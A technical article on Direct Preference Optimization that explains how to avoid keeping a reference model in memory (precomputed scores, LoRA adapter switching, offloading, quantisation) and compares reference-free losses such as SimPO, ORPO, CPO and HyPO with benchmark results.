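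The backward pass takes the most time in full fine-tuning, with at least half of the operations. With LoRA and no recomputation, it takes only about a third, roughly as much as the reference model's forward pass. Across the set-ups, the reference model takes between a fifth and a third of the operations, and a three-epoch run that keeps it loaded computes the same reference scores three times.

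## Ways to train without keeping a second model loaded

*ORPO* (2024), which proposes a loss without a reference model, gives the usual reason for thinking that DPO needs two models in memory. It counts two copies of the SFT model during DPO training, one frozen and one in training, and four forward passes per batch, because each model has to process both the chosen and the rejected responses. Written out as premises, the argument is:

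1. The DPO loss contains the reference model's log-probabilities for both responses.
2. Computing them requires the reference model's weights.
3. The program has to compute them during training.
4. Therefore, both models have to be in memory throughout training.

In standard offline DPO, the reference model is needed to compute the log-probability of each response, log π_ref(y|x), but this can be done before training. The value depends on the prompt, the response and the reference model's weights. All three are fixed before the first training step, so the program can compute the value once, save it to a file and read it during training.

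The claim that DPO needs two models in memory also depends on the reference model being a separate full copy on the same GPUs as the trained model. Even when the reference scores must be computed during training, the program can use the frozen weights under a LoRA adapter as the reference, load the reference model from CPU memory when needed, or split it across several GPUs.

### Scoring the dataset before training

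Precomputation has five steps:

1. Load the reference model and prepare every pair exactly as for training, with the same prompt template, tokenizer and length limit.
2. Run the prompt and the chosen response through the model without gradients, and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens. Do the same for the rejected response.
3. Save the two sums with the pair, so that they stay together when the program shuffles the data.
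4. Remove the reference model from GPU memory.
5. Train, reading the two sums for each pair instead of running the reference model.

In pseudocode:

```
# before training
for pair in dataset:
    with no_gradients():
        pair.ref_w = response_logprob(reference, pair.x, pair.y_w)
        pair.ref_l = response_logprob(reference, pair.x, pair.y_l)
save(dataset)
unload(reference)

# during training
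pol_margin = pol_w - pol_l               # from the trained model
ref_margin = pair.ref_w - pair.ref_l     # from the file
loss = -log_sigmoid(beta * (pol_margin - ref_margin))
```

For the earlier pair, the file would store the reference log-probabilities, −20 and −15, and the training loss would be the same as with the reference model loaded.

Storing two 32-bit numbers per pair for 64,000 pairs takes 64,000 × 2 × 4 bytes, or about 0.5 MB. A 16-bit reference model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB, about 30,000 times as much. The DPO loss needs only one number per pair, the reference model's margin (−5 in the example). Keeping both numbers lets developers monitor the implicit reward of each response and use losses such as those of f-DPO, which transform each ratio before subtracting. Length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, works with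 the same two numbers because the dataset already gives the lengths.

The reference model is normally the checkpoint from which training starts, so the program can often load that checkpoint once, score the dataset with it, and then train the same weights without loading a second model. Tao and colleagues describe this procedure in open-instruct, the post-training code of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

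Because scoring involves no backward pass, the program can process more pairs at once than in training. Tao and colleagues point out that the two responses in a pair share a prompt, which the model processes twice unless the software reuses the result. With a 500-token prompt and two 500-token responses, reusing it reduces the total from 2,000 tokens to 1,500.

### What precomputation saves

Scoring the dataset takes one forward pass over every pair. A live reference model repeats that pass in every epoch, so precomputation saves computation only from the second epoch on. The table uses the earlier estimates of operations per token, where N is the number of parameters.

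| Epochs | Full fine-tuning with recomputation: live reference | Stored scores | Saving | LoRA without recomputation: live reference | Stored scores | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10N | 10N | 0% | 6N | 6N | 0% |
| 2 | 20N | 18N | 10% | 12N | 10N | 17% |
| 3 | 30N | 26N | 13% | 18N | 14N | 22% |
| 10 | 100N | 82N | 18% | 60N | 42N | 30% |

With more epochs, the savings approach the reference model's full share of the work, 20% and 33%. A single-epoch recipe, such as the one for Limite 1B, would save memory but no operations.

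The claim in *ORPO* that a loss without a reference model needs half as many forward passes per batch holds only against DPO that runs the reference model during training. With stored reference scores, DPO needs two forward passes per pair in each epoch, the same as ORPO, plus two passes at the start to compute the scores. Over three epochs, DPO needs 12 forward passes per pair with a live reference model and 8 with stored scores, while ORPO needs 6.

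The stored scores don't depend on β, the learning rate, the random seed or the order of the pairs, so one file can serve many runs. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained each starting model with five values of β for up to three epochs. For each starting model, a live reference model would process the dataset up to 15 times, while precomputation needs one pass.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives timings for a similar approach in reinforcement learning. Its method, KAPPO, uses statistics about the rewards that the reference model's responses earn on each prompt. The researchers generated 225,000 responses, 30 for each of 7,500 maths problems, and stored their rewards. This took about half an hour, or 4–5% of the 10 to 12 hours needed for one training run. They reused the stored rewards in every run with the same starting model and dataset, even when they changed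 β, the learning rate or the seed. Over ten runs, generating and scoring the responses therefore took less than 0.5% of the total time. DPO stores log-probabilities instead of rewards and doesn't have to generate any responses, so its scoring pass takes less computation per response.

The savings are much larger with several reference models. Wu and Echarghaoui trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters against seven references totaling about 44 billion. In 16-bit format, the references take 88 GB, compared with 8 GB for the trained model's weights, gradients and optimizer state. They would also need about 88 billion operations per token, while training the small model needs about 3 billion. Wu and Echarghaoui calculated all the reference quantities beforehand because running the references repeatedly would have exceeded their compute budget. For one training set of 5,000 pairs, the scores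 from all seven models fit into 280 kB. The references can also be loaded onto the GPU one at a time, so they need at most 28 GB of memory, the size of the largest.

With a single reference, Roitman expects precomputation to let each GPU process 4 to 8 pairs at a time instead of 1 or 2. The claim that it doubles the available memory can be true of the memory left for activations, depending on how full the GPUs are. In the earlier example of full fine-tuning with 70 billion parameters, the trained model and its reference together need 1,260 GB. Sixteen 80 GB GPUs have 1,280 GB, which leaves 20 GB for everything else. Unloading the reference model raises this to 160 GB, eight times as much. With 32 GPUs, the free space grows from 1,300 GB to 1,440 GB, an increase of 11%.

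Larger batches per GPU can make better use of the hardware, though they don't reduce the number of operations. In Roitman's example of eight GPUs and 64 pairs per update, each GPU processes two pairs at a time and accumulates gradients over four rounds. With eight pairs at a time, one round would be enough.

### Defaults in training software

Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the manual page for open-instruct, describes a script that computes and stores the reference log-probabilities before training, then removes the reference model from memory. No training losses appear until this first step finishes, so a normal run can look stuck. The page includes commands for reproducing the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models with this script. In a test with Llama 3.1, Ai2's researchers combined stored log-probabilities with separate forward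 passes for the chosen and rejected responses, which reduced memory use and left the training loss nearly identical.

Fireworks AI, which offers hosted training, also caches reference scores before DPO begins. Its example for Qwen3 8B passes the cache to the loss function in place of a reference model.

TRL, the library that contains Hugging Face's DPO trainer, can do the same if users set `precompute_ref_log_probs=True`, which is off by default. They can also set a separate batch size for the scoring pass, which otherwise uses the training batch size. TRL trains for three epochs by default, so turning the option on would usually save computation as well as memory.

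Some training software loads a frozen copy of the starting model by default, which helps explain why people believe that DPO needs two models. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), the DPO configurations named no reference model, so LLaMA-Factory, running on top of TRL, made a frozen copy of whatever model DPO started from. The copy was the final SFT checkpoint in runs that began with SFT, and the base model in runs that applied DPO directly to Llama 3.1 8B.

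Hugging Face's manual rules out three combinations with stored scores:

| Setting | Why it conflicts with stored scores |
|---|---|
| A reference model that TRL updates during training | The stored scores become out of date after the first update. |
| A streaming dataset, for training or evaluation | The program receives examples as it goes, so it has no complete dataset to score beforehand. |
| Liger kernels, which combine several GPU operations to save time and memory | TRL doesn't support the combination. |

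Only the conflict with a changing reference model is mathematical. A developer can save a finite stream as an ordinary dataset and score that. The Liger restriction seems specific to TRL's implementation, because Ai2's script supports Liger kernels and also stores the scores.

### When one scoring pass is not enough

Tao and colleagues write that, for mixture-of-experts models, precomputing the reference scores removes the need to keep a second model in memory but fixes the reference for the whole run. This comes from a discussion of design, and they didn't test it by running DPO on their new training system. The limitation matters for methods such as TR-DPO, which update the reference during training. With soft updates after every step, each score would be valid for only one step, so storing it would be pointless.

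If the program instead replaces the reference model outright with a copy of the trained model every 512 steps, it could score the data in sections. The two models are identical at the moment of copying, so the trained model could score the pairs for the next 512 steps itself (32,768 pairs at 64 per step), and the program wouldn't need a second copy. This saves memory but no computation, because the program has to score each pair again every time that pair comes up in training. TRL doesn't offer this option.

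In online DPO, the model being trained generates the responses during training, so the reference model can't score them all beforehand. Developers who train in rounds can generate all the responses for a round, score them, unload the reference model and then train. If the current model becomes the reference for the round, it can score its own responses before the first update. If the reference is still the original SFT model, the program has to load it once per round. With continuous sampling, there is no break between rounds for scoring, so the program needs access to the reference model's weights throughout training.

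Some losses need more than one number per response. Token-level DPO compares the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position. For 64,000 pairs with two responses of 500 tokens each and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, storing these in 16-bit format would take

64,000 × 2 × 500 × 128,256 × 2 bytes ≈ 16.4 TB

This is about 32 million times the size of the file for ordinary DPO. Reading that much data every epoch could also take longer than running the reference model. A method that needs only the reference probability of each response token requires much less storage, about 256 MB in 32-bit format.

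KTO also scores prompts with responses from other examples, and those combinations change whenever the program shuffles the data. A developer can store their scores in advance only by fixing the combinations before training. AuxDPO needs gradients from the reference model as well as log-probabilities, so two numbers per pair aren't enough for it either.

DPO for video models has yet another difficulty. A diffusion model generates a video by removing noise step by step, and it has no simple log-probability for the result. The loss in *Reg-DPO* uses the model's prediction error instead. For the chosen video, the reference term is

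‖y_w − y_ref(x_t, t)‖²

where x_t is a noisy version of the video at noise level t and y_w is the correct output for it. Training normally draws a new noise level and new noise each time it uses a video, so the reference model's error changes too. A developer could store errors for a fixed set of noisy versions, but training would then see less variety. The Reg-DPO researchers keep the reference model available during training. They do precompute the text encoder's output for each prompt, because the prompts stay the same.

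### Checking that the scores match

Stored scores are useful only if they match what the model being trained would have produced before its first update. Small differences are normal because computers round the result of each operation, and a different batch size or GPU program can add the same numbers in a different order. If this causes a random error of about 0.01 in each token's log-probability, the errors partly cancel over 500 tokens and leave a typical total error of √500 × 0.01, or about 0.22. With β = 0.1, this changes the implicit reward by about 0.02 and the pair's weight in the gradient by less than 0.01.

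The file format can introduce a larger error. For magnitudes between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so a log-probability of −301 is saved as −300 or −302. The 32-bit format is accurate to about 0.00002 in that range, and the larger file is still only half a megabyte.

Preparing the text differently for scoring and training can do far more damage. By default, TRL cuts each sequence off after 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. If the scoring program doesn't apply this limit, and a chosen response continues for 400 tokens past it with an average log-probability of −1, the stored score is 400 too low. With β = 0.1, the response starts training with an implicit reward of 40 instead of 0, and the pair's weight is practically zero, so the model learns almost nothing from it. If the same thing happens to a rejected response, the pair starts with a margin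 of −40 and keeps its full weight for a long time.

Fireworks AI recommends versioning the cache by tokenizer and exact base model revision. It makes sense to record the prompt template and length limit too, because the scores need to be recomputed if any of these four things changes, but not if only β changes.

The first training loss can be used to check the stored scores. If they match the starting checkpoint, the DPO loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.693. This check doesn't apply when the reference is deliberately stronger than the starting checkpoint. Other losses start at different values, such as 25 for IPO with β = 0.1.

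The average loss can hide errors, though. If both responses in a pair have a score that is 10 too low, the errors cancel and the loss is still 0.693. A low β also makes errors less visible. With β = 0.01, an error of 10 in the margin of log-ratios changes the loss only from 0.693 to 0.644. It's safer to check before training that the log-ratio of each response is close to zero.

The first loss shown may also be an average, since TRL reports every ten steps by default. It can therefore be below 0.693 because the model has started to learn. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would also make the log-ratios differ from zero, but TRL disables it in both models by default.

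### Switching off a LoRA adapter

With a LoRA adapter, the reference model's weights are usually in memory already. For each weight matrix W that has an adapter, the trained model uses W + BA, where B and A are small trainable matrices (implementations also multiply BA by a constant). B normally starts at zero, so the trained model is initially identical to the original. The program can recover the original model at any time during training by leaving out BA.

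To compute the loss, the program runs each batch twice, once with the adapter on to get the trained model's log-probabilities and once with it off to get the reference model's. It keeps what it needs for the gradient from the run with the adapter on, and only the summed log-probabilities from the other. In the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model, the weights, adapter and optimizer state take 16.6 GB, instead of 32.6 GB with a separate reference model.

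Switching the adapter off saves memory but not time, since the reference pass still runs in every epoch. Precomputation would remove the repeated passes, saving about 22% of the operations in a three-epoch LoRA run without activation recomputation, but it would hardly reduce memory any further. Adapter switching is more useful for new responses or streaming data, because the reference model is always available. It doesn't work with full fine-tuning, where training overwrites the original weights.

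Switching off the adapter gives the wrong reference model if SFT also used a LoRA adapter and DPO continues training it. The SFT checkpoint is the base model plus the SFT adapter, so switching the adapter off leaves the base model from before SFT. The implicit reward would then measure the combined effect of SFT and DPO.

If SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 40 and that of the rejected response by 30, then with β = 0.1 the pair starts DPO with a margin of 1. Its loss is 0.313 instead of 0.693, and its weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. The pair therefore has the loss and weight of a partly learned pair before any DPO training. Checking the log-ratios before training would reveal the mistake.

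Developers can avoid it in several ways:

- Merge the SFT adapter into the base weights, then add a new adapter for DPO. Switching off the new one gives the SFT checkpoint.
- Keep the SFT adapter frozen and active, and train a second adapter on top of it. The program then switches off only the second one.
- Make a frozen copy of the SFT adapter for the reference pass and train the original. For an adapter with 40 million parameters, the copy takes 80 MB in 16-bit format.
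- Score the dataset with the complete SFT checkpoint before the first update.

Hugging Face's TRL manual explains how to load an existing adapter and continue training it with DPO. The trainer's default reference, the model as it was before DPO started, would be correct here. The risk of using the wrong reference therefore mainly affects custom programs that switch off every adapter. Even with TRL, the first log-ratios are worth a quick check.

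TRL can't update the reference during training if the adapter set-up has no separate reference model, because there is no second set of weights to update. Fireworks AI's training jobs support only full fine-tuning, so users have no adapter to switch off and need the stored scores instead.

### Moving the reference model to CPU memory

A live reference model doesn't have to stay on the GPU between forward passes. The program can keep the weights in main memory, copy them to the GPU to score a batch, and then free the space. Since the weights never change, it doesn't need to copy them back.

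Offloading the reference model can save less memory than the model's full size, because the GPU still has to hold it during scoring. Offloading helps because the reference model and the trained model's activations don't need to be on the GPU at the same time. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB for training plus 20 GB for activations, and the reference model takes 16 GB. With the reference model loaded throughout, the peak is 128 + 16 + 20 = 164 GB. With offloading, it is 128 + 20 = 148 GB. If the activations take only 5 GB, offloading lowers the peak from 149 GB to 144 GB, because scoring still needs 128 + 16 GB. Copying one layer at a time would save more in this case, since the whole reference model would never be on the GPU.

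Offloading can be slow. In *Reg-DPO*, it added a minute per batch and saved 10 GB per GPU. The reference model has 14 billion parameters and takes 28 GB in 16-bit format, or 3.5 GB per GPU if the run's eight GPUs share it equally. In that case, only about a third of the saving would come from the reference model.

The copying itself should take much less than a minute, since a connection that carries 25 GB per second could move 28 GB in just over a second. Repeated transfers and the work of managing several modules may explain the rest of the delay, so a different implementation could be much faster. But the same delay at every step would add almost 17 hours per epoch to a language-model run with 1,000 steps per epoch. The earlier estimate for scoring 64,000 pairs with an 8-billion-parameter model was an hour and a half in total.

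Scoring many batches per transfer reduces the delay. If the program loads the reference model, scores the pairs for the next 50 steps and then unloads it, an epoch of 1,000 steps needs 20 transfers instead of 1,000. This also works for streaming data, as long as the program can buffer the next few thousand examples.

A developer with several GPUs can also give the reference model its own GPU. A user on Hugging Face's forum who counted eight models on four GPUs was asking for this. The reference GPU sends back only two numbers per pair, so communication is negligible. In full fine-tuning with recomputation, training takes about four times as many operations as scoring, so one reference GPU could keep up with four training GPUs. With fewer training GPUs, it would be idle part of the time.

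### Splitting the reference model or storing it at lower precision

The reference model can be split across GPUs so that each holds only a share of its weights, as the third stage of ZeRO does for the trained model. An 8-billion-parameter reference model then takes 2 GB on each of eight GPUs instead of 16 GB. If it has 32 layers of equal size, each GPU also needs about 0.5 GB for the layer in use.

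The total across the GPUs is still 16 GB, and collecting the weights takes time, especially for mixture-of-experts models. Tao and colleagues therefore keep the experts in place and send the tokens to the GPUs that hold them. They note that a reference model could use the same forward path, but they haven't measured how well this works for DPO.

Lower precision also reduces the total, to 8 GB in 8-bit format or 4 GB in 4-bit. TRL loads weights in 32-bit format by default when a user gives it a model's name instead of a loaded model, so checking that setting may be the easiest way to save memory.

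Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits changes the reference model's log-probabilities. These errors can have a consistent direction, unlike the small random errors from different batch sizes. Suppose rounding lowers the log-probability by 0.02 per token on average, and the chosen response has 500 tokens while the rejected one has 300. The total error is 10 for the chosen response and 6 for the rejected one, so the margin of log-ratios starts at 4 instead of 0. With β = 0.1, the pair starts with a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.5. Pairs whose rejected response is longer start with a weight above 0.5, so training would begin with a bias that depends on length.

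This problem disappears when both models use the same rounded weights. If the trained model consists of a 4-bit base and a LoRA adapter, switching off the adapter gives exactly the model that training started from. Likewise, a developer who plans to train on a 4-bit base should compute the stored scores with that base, because scores from the 16-bit original would bring the mismatch back.

### Choosing between the methods

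For a fixed dataset and a fixed reference, precomputation is usually the best choice because it removes the reference model from memory without adding any operations. If training uses LoRA and the responses are new or streaming, switching off the adapter is simpler. Offloading, splitting and lower precision are more useful in full fine-tuning when a live reference has to compute the scores. The table compares the methods for an 8-billion-parameter reference model, assuming eight GPUs where a method splits the model.

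| Method | Memory for the reference model on each training GPU | Extra time | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 16-bit copy | 16 GB | One forward pass over the data per epoch | None, apart from memory |
| Precomputation | None during training | One forward pass over the data in total | Fixed reference and responses; the loss must need only a few numbers per response |
| Switching off a LoRA adapter | No separate weights | One forward pass per epoch | LoRA only; the model without the adapter must be the right reference |
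| CPU memory | Up to 16 GB while scoring, none otherwise | One forward pass per epoch, plus transfers | Needs enough CPU memory; frequent transfers can be very slow |
| Separate GPU | None | Little, if scoring keeps up with training | Needs another GPU with room for the model |
| Split across eight GPUs | 2 GB, plus the layer in use | One forward pass per epoch, plus communication | Needs fast connections between the GPUs |
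| 4-bit copy | 4 GB | One forward pass per epoch, plus converting the weights | Scores differ from those of a 16-bit starting checkpoint |

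## Objectives that drop the reference model

A reference-free objective computes the preference loss from the trained model's probabilities alone, so it needs neither a second model nor a file of stored scores. The simplest one deletes the reference term from the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x))

When Liu and colleagues tested this version, it scored below DPO and its answers were about twice as long. In DPO, the reference term cancels the effect of response length on the starting log-probabilities and gives each pair its own baseline. Without that term, training needs other ways to correct for length and to keep the model from drifting into poor text.

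### SimPO: average log-probability and a fixed margin

Meng and colleagues deal with length by dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens. The loss of their method, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), is

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin, the same for every pair.

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and a log-probability of −180, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100. The rejected response's total is higher by 80 only because it is shorter. To make the totals equal, training would have to raise the chosen response's average from −0.9 to −0.5 per token, even though it is already slightly higher than the rejected response's average of −1.0. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the quantity inside σ is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, so the loss is 1.17 and the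 pair has a weight of 0.69 in the gradient. The weight drops to 0.5 when the averages differ by γ/β, which is 0.5 here, and to 0.12 when they differ by 1.5.

Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. SimPO divides β by the response length, so these β values are closer to DPO's than they look. For a 200-token response, β = 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, which is also the β that worked best for DPO in the Mistral runs by Liu and colleagues.

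Meng and colleagues removed parts of the loss one at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows win rates for two versions of Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with a correction for length only on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Base with SFT: AlpacaEval 2 | Base with SFT: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
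| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

Length normalisation matters most in SimPO. Without it, the trained model wrote long, repetitive text and usually scored below DPO. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with normalisation. DPO's intermediate value suggests that its reference term only partly corrects for length.

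As the margin γ grew, the implicit reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose only at first and then fell, and the chosen responses became less likely.

Nothing in the SimPO loss holds the model near its starting point. If the average log-probability per token falls by the same amount for both responses, the loss stays the same. Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence from the SFT model, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of language models. But they measured it on the chosen responses of held-out pairs, so it gives little information about the text the trained model generates itself.

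### ORPO and CPO: adding the likelihood of the chosen response

ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines SFT and preference training in one loss, so developers can apply it directly to a base model. Let p(y) be the exponential of a response's average log-probability per token. The odds of the response are p/(1 − p), and the loss is

L = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log[p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w))] − log[p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l))] )

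The first term is the usual SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second favours the chosen response over the rejected one, and λ sets its weight.

The SFT term discourages both probabilities from falling together. Suppose λ = 1 and p is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1 and 0.667, so the second term is −log 0.6 = 0.51, and the SFT term is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the probabilities fall to 0.05 and 0.04, the second term rises only to 0.58, but the SFT term rises to 3.00.

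CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization), the translation loss proposed by Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, also includes a likelihood term. It compares total log-probabilities and has no odds:

L = −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w|x) − β log π_θ(y_l|x)) − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

*Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) summarises the justification for dropping the reference model in CPO. If DPO's reference were an ideal model that matched the distribution of the preferred responses exactly, its loss could not exceed, up to a constant, the loss with a uniform reference, which is the first term of CPO. The SFT term then takes the role of the KL penalty. This result is weaker than DPO's derivation, because minimising an upper bound on a loss doesn't necessarily minimise the loss itself, and the ideal reference is not the SFT checkpoint that DPO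 uses.

Methods older than CPO also used likelihood in this way. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes SLiC-HF, whose ranking term is max(0, δ − log π_θ(y_w|x) + log π_θ(y_l|x)). Once the chosen response's log-probability is δ above the rejected one's, this term is zero and only an added likelihood term affects the weights. RRHF, another early method, ranks several responses by average log-probability and adds a likelihood term for the best one.

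Each loss therefore limits training differently:

| Loss | What it compares | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratios to the reference model | A separate baseline for each pair, and β |
| SimPO | Average log-probabilities | Length normalisation, the shrinking weight of each pair and a low learning rate |
| ORPO | Log-odds based on average log-probabilities | The likelihood of the chosen response |
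| CPO | Total log-probabilities | The likelihood of the chosen response |
| SLiC-HF | Total log-probabilities | A cut-off at δ, and the likelihood of a good response |

If the chosen responses are mediocre, a likelihood term keeps the model close to mediocre text.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) tested whether ORPO needs its SFT term by training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tuning the learning rate for each version.

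| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ORPO with its SFT term | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT | ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Completing SFT first and then training with only the odds term brought ORPO close to DPO. Keeping the likelihood term in the second stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by about ten points. At least on this dataset, a good starting checkpoint and a low learning rate therefore seem to protect the model better than continuing to train it to imitate the chosen responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues also multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient β, which the original ORPO lacks. In a separate set of runs with the same model, tuning β added 3.5 points.

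### The case for dropping the reference

DPO trains a ratio of two models' probabilities, but only the trained model generates the text users receive. Meng and colleagues found that, in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the trained model gave the rejected response a higher average log-probability per token than the chosen one. In SimPO, the reward is this average multiplied by a factor β, so the reward and the average can't rank a pair differently. SimPO's reward also ranked more held-out pairs correctly than DPO's did.

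However, Chen and colleagues found that higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better text, so the quality of SimPO's output is stronger evidence for the method. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from Meng and colleagues, who tuned every method.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base with SFT | 15.1% | 21.5% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
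| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 24.5% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, base with SFT | 18.2% | 22.0% | 12.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 28.5% | 28.9% |

SimPO beat DPO by about four to six points in every row, while ORPO and CPO, which also have no reference model, scored below DPO. So dropping the reference model can't by itself explain SimPO's lead. SimPO's combination of length normalisation and a margin seems to matter.

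Some evidence also comes from human users. After SimPO training, Gemma 2 9B moved from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, making it the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters in September 2024. However, this compares SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO.

Saving compute and memory is a weaker argument for dropping the reference model. SimPO's savings were modest compared with DPO with the reference model loaded during training, and storing the reference scores removes most of the difference.

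### The case for keeping it

Meng and colleagues acknowledge that, without regularisation towards a reference model, a model could in principle reach a low SimPO loss while its output degenerates, but they did not see this in well-tuned runs.

Çağatan and Akgün (*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, 2025) tested a related risk in online reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for text it has just written. Like Liu and colleagues, they derive the basic loss without a reference term by maximising the reward plus an entropy bonus. They treat length normalisation and the margin γ, which don't follow from this derivation, as practical additions.

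They then trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation task with this entropy objective. For a response y, the reward was

r(x,y) − (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

In the comparison runs, the second term was the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the trained model has learned to write a 100-token string of gibberish that the reward model scores highly. The string's log-probability is −100 under the trained model and −400 under the reference model. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.05 × 300 = 15, which can outweigh a high reward. The entropy objective instead adds a bonus to the reward, the same bonus it would add for a good summary with the same probability, because it doesn't compare the text with what the SFT model would write.

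At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where training with the KL penalty works well, every model trained with the entropy bonus over-optimised, meaning that it raised the learned reward at the expense of quality. Lower rates gave mixed results:

- The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at 10⁻⁷ and improved on its SFT checkpoint, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus at all.
- The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT checkpoint at 10⁻⁷ or at 5 × 10⁻⁸, with any of the coefficients.
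- The 6.9-billion-parameter model was stable at 10⁻⁷.

Restricting the size of each update did not prevent over-optimisation in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Reversing the sign of the bonus, so that lower entropy increased the reward, prevented it in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Each configuration ran only once, so part of the odd pattern across sizes may be due to chance.

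These results don't show that SimPO fails, because SimPO trains on a fixed dataset and never rewards new text. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed data and the margin γ supply some of the stability that the reference model provides in online training. As support, they plotted the reference model's average log-probability margin in each batch of a DPO run. It stayed within a narrow range, so a constant might be able to replace it. But batch averages hide differences between pairs. The comparison with γ is also loose, because they describe the reference margin as typically slightly negative, which makes the DPO loss easier to satisfy, while a positive γ makes the SimPO loss harder to satisfy.

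A reference may also help when the starting model is weak. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained SFT checkpoints on different shares of the UltraChat dataset before preference training. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did better than the reference-free losses. With about 10%, every method reached at least 95% of its full-dataset score.

The most direct test of the reference term compares SimPO with length-normalised DPO. The two losses differ only in that SimPO subtracts a fixed margin instead of the reference model's average log-probabilities. One open post-training project ran both on UltraFeedback from an early SFT checkpoint, using the same learning rate for all the runs below.

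| Loss | β | Epochs | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 1 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint, and the project adopted it. The result is some evidence for keeping the reference model, but it is not decisive, because the developers tried six settings for length-normalised DPO and only two for SimPO. The settings mattered, as scores for length-normalised DPO varied by more than ten points. Cutting its training from three epochs to one added 3.9 points, nearly as much as its best lead over SimPO.

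### HyPO: using the reference only when it agrees with the label

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, keep the reference model for some pairs and ignore it for others. Their method is Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO. (It is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues.)

Objectives that drop the reference model address a problem that arises when the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is −3 under the reference model and −1 under the trained model, with β = 1. The difference between these margins is 2, so DPO gives the pair a weight of σ(−2), or 0.119. The pair then contributes little to training, even though the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable as the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues call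 this "premature satisfaction".

HyPO replaces a negative reference margin with zero. With Δ_θ for the trained model's log-probability margin and Δ_ref for the reference model's, the loss is

L = −log σ( β(Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref)) )

In the example, the weight rises from 0.119 to σ(1), or 0.731. When the reference model favours the chosen response, the loss is the same as DPO's.

The size of this change depends on β. For a long response, a reference margin of −50 and a trained margin of −20 would be more typical. With β = 0.1, DPO gives that pair a weight of 0.05 and HyPO gives it 0.88. With β = 0.01, the weights are 0.43 and 0.55. Lowering β therefore also reduces premature satisfaction, but it lets the model move further on every other pair.

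A better reference model doesn't remove the problem. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on the UltraFeedback training data for three versions of Llama 3 8B. Even the version trained with SimPO assigned the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of pairs. But this figure uses total log-probabilities, so it includes pairs in which the chosen response is less probable just because it is longer. On such pairs, HyPO pushes the longer response's total above the shorter one's, which may encourage longer answers.

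The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base with SFT | 22.6% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
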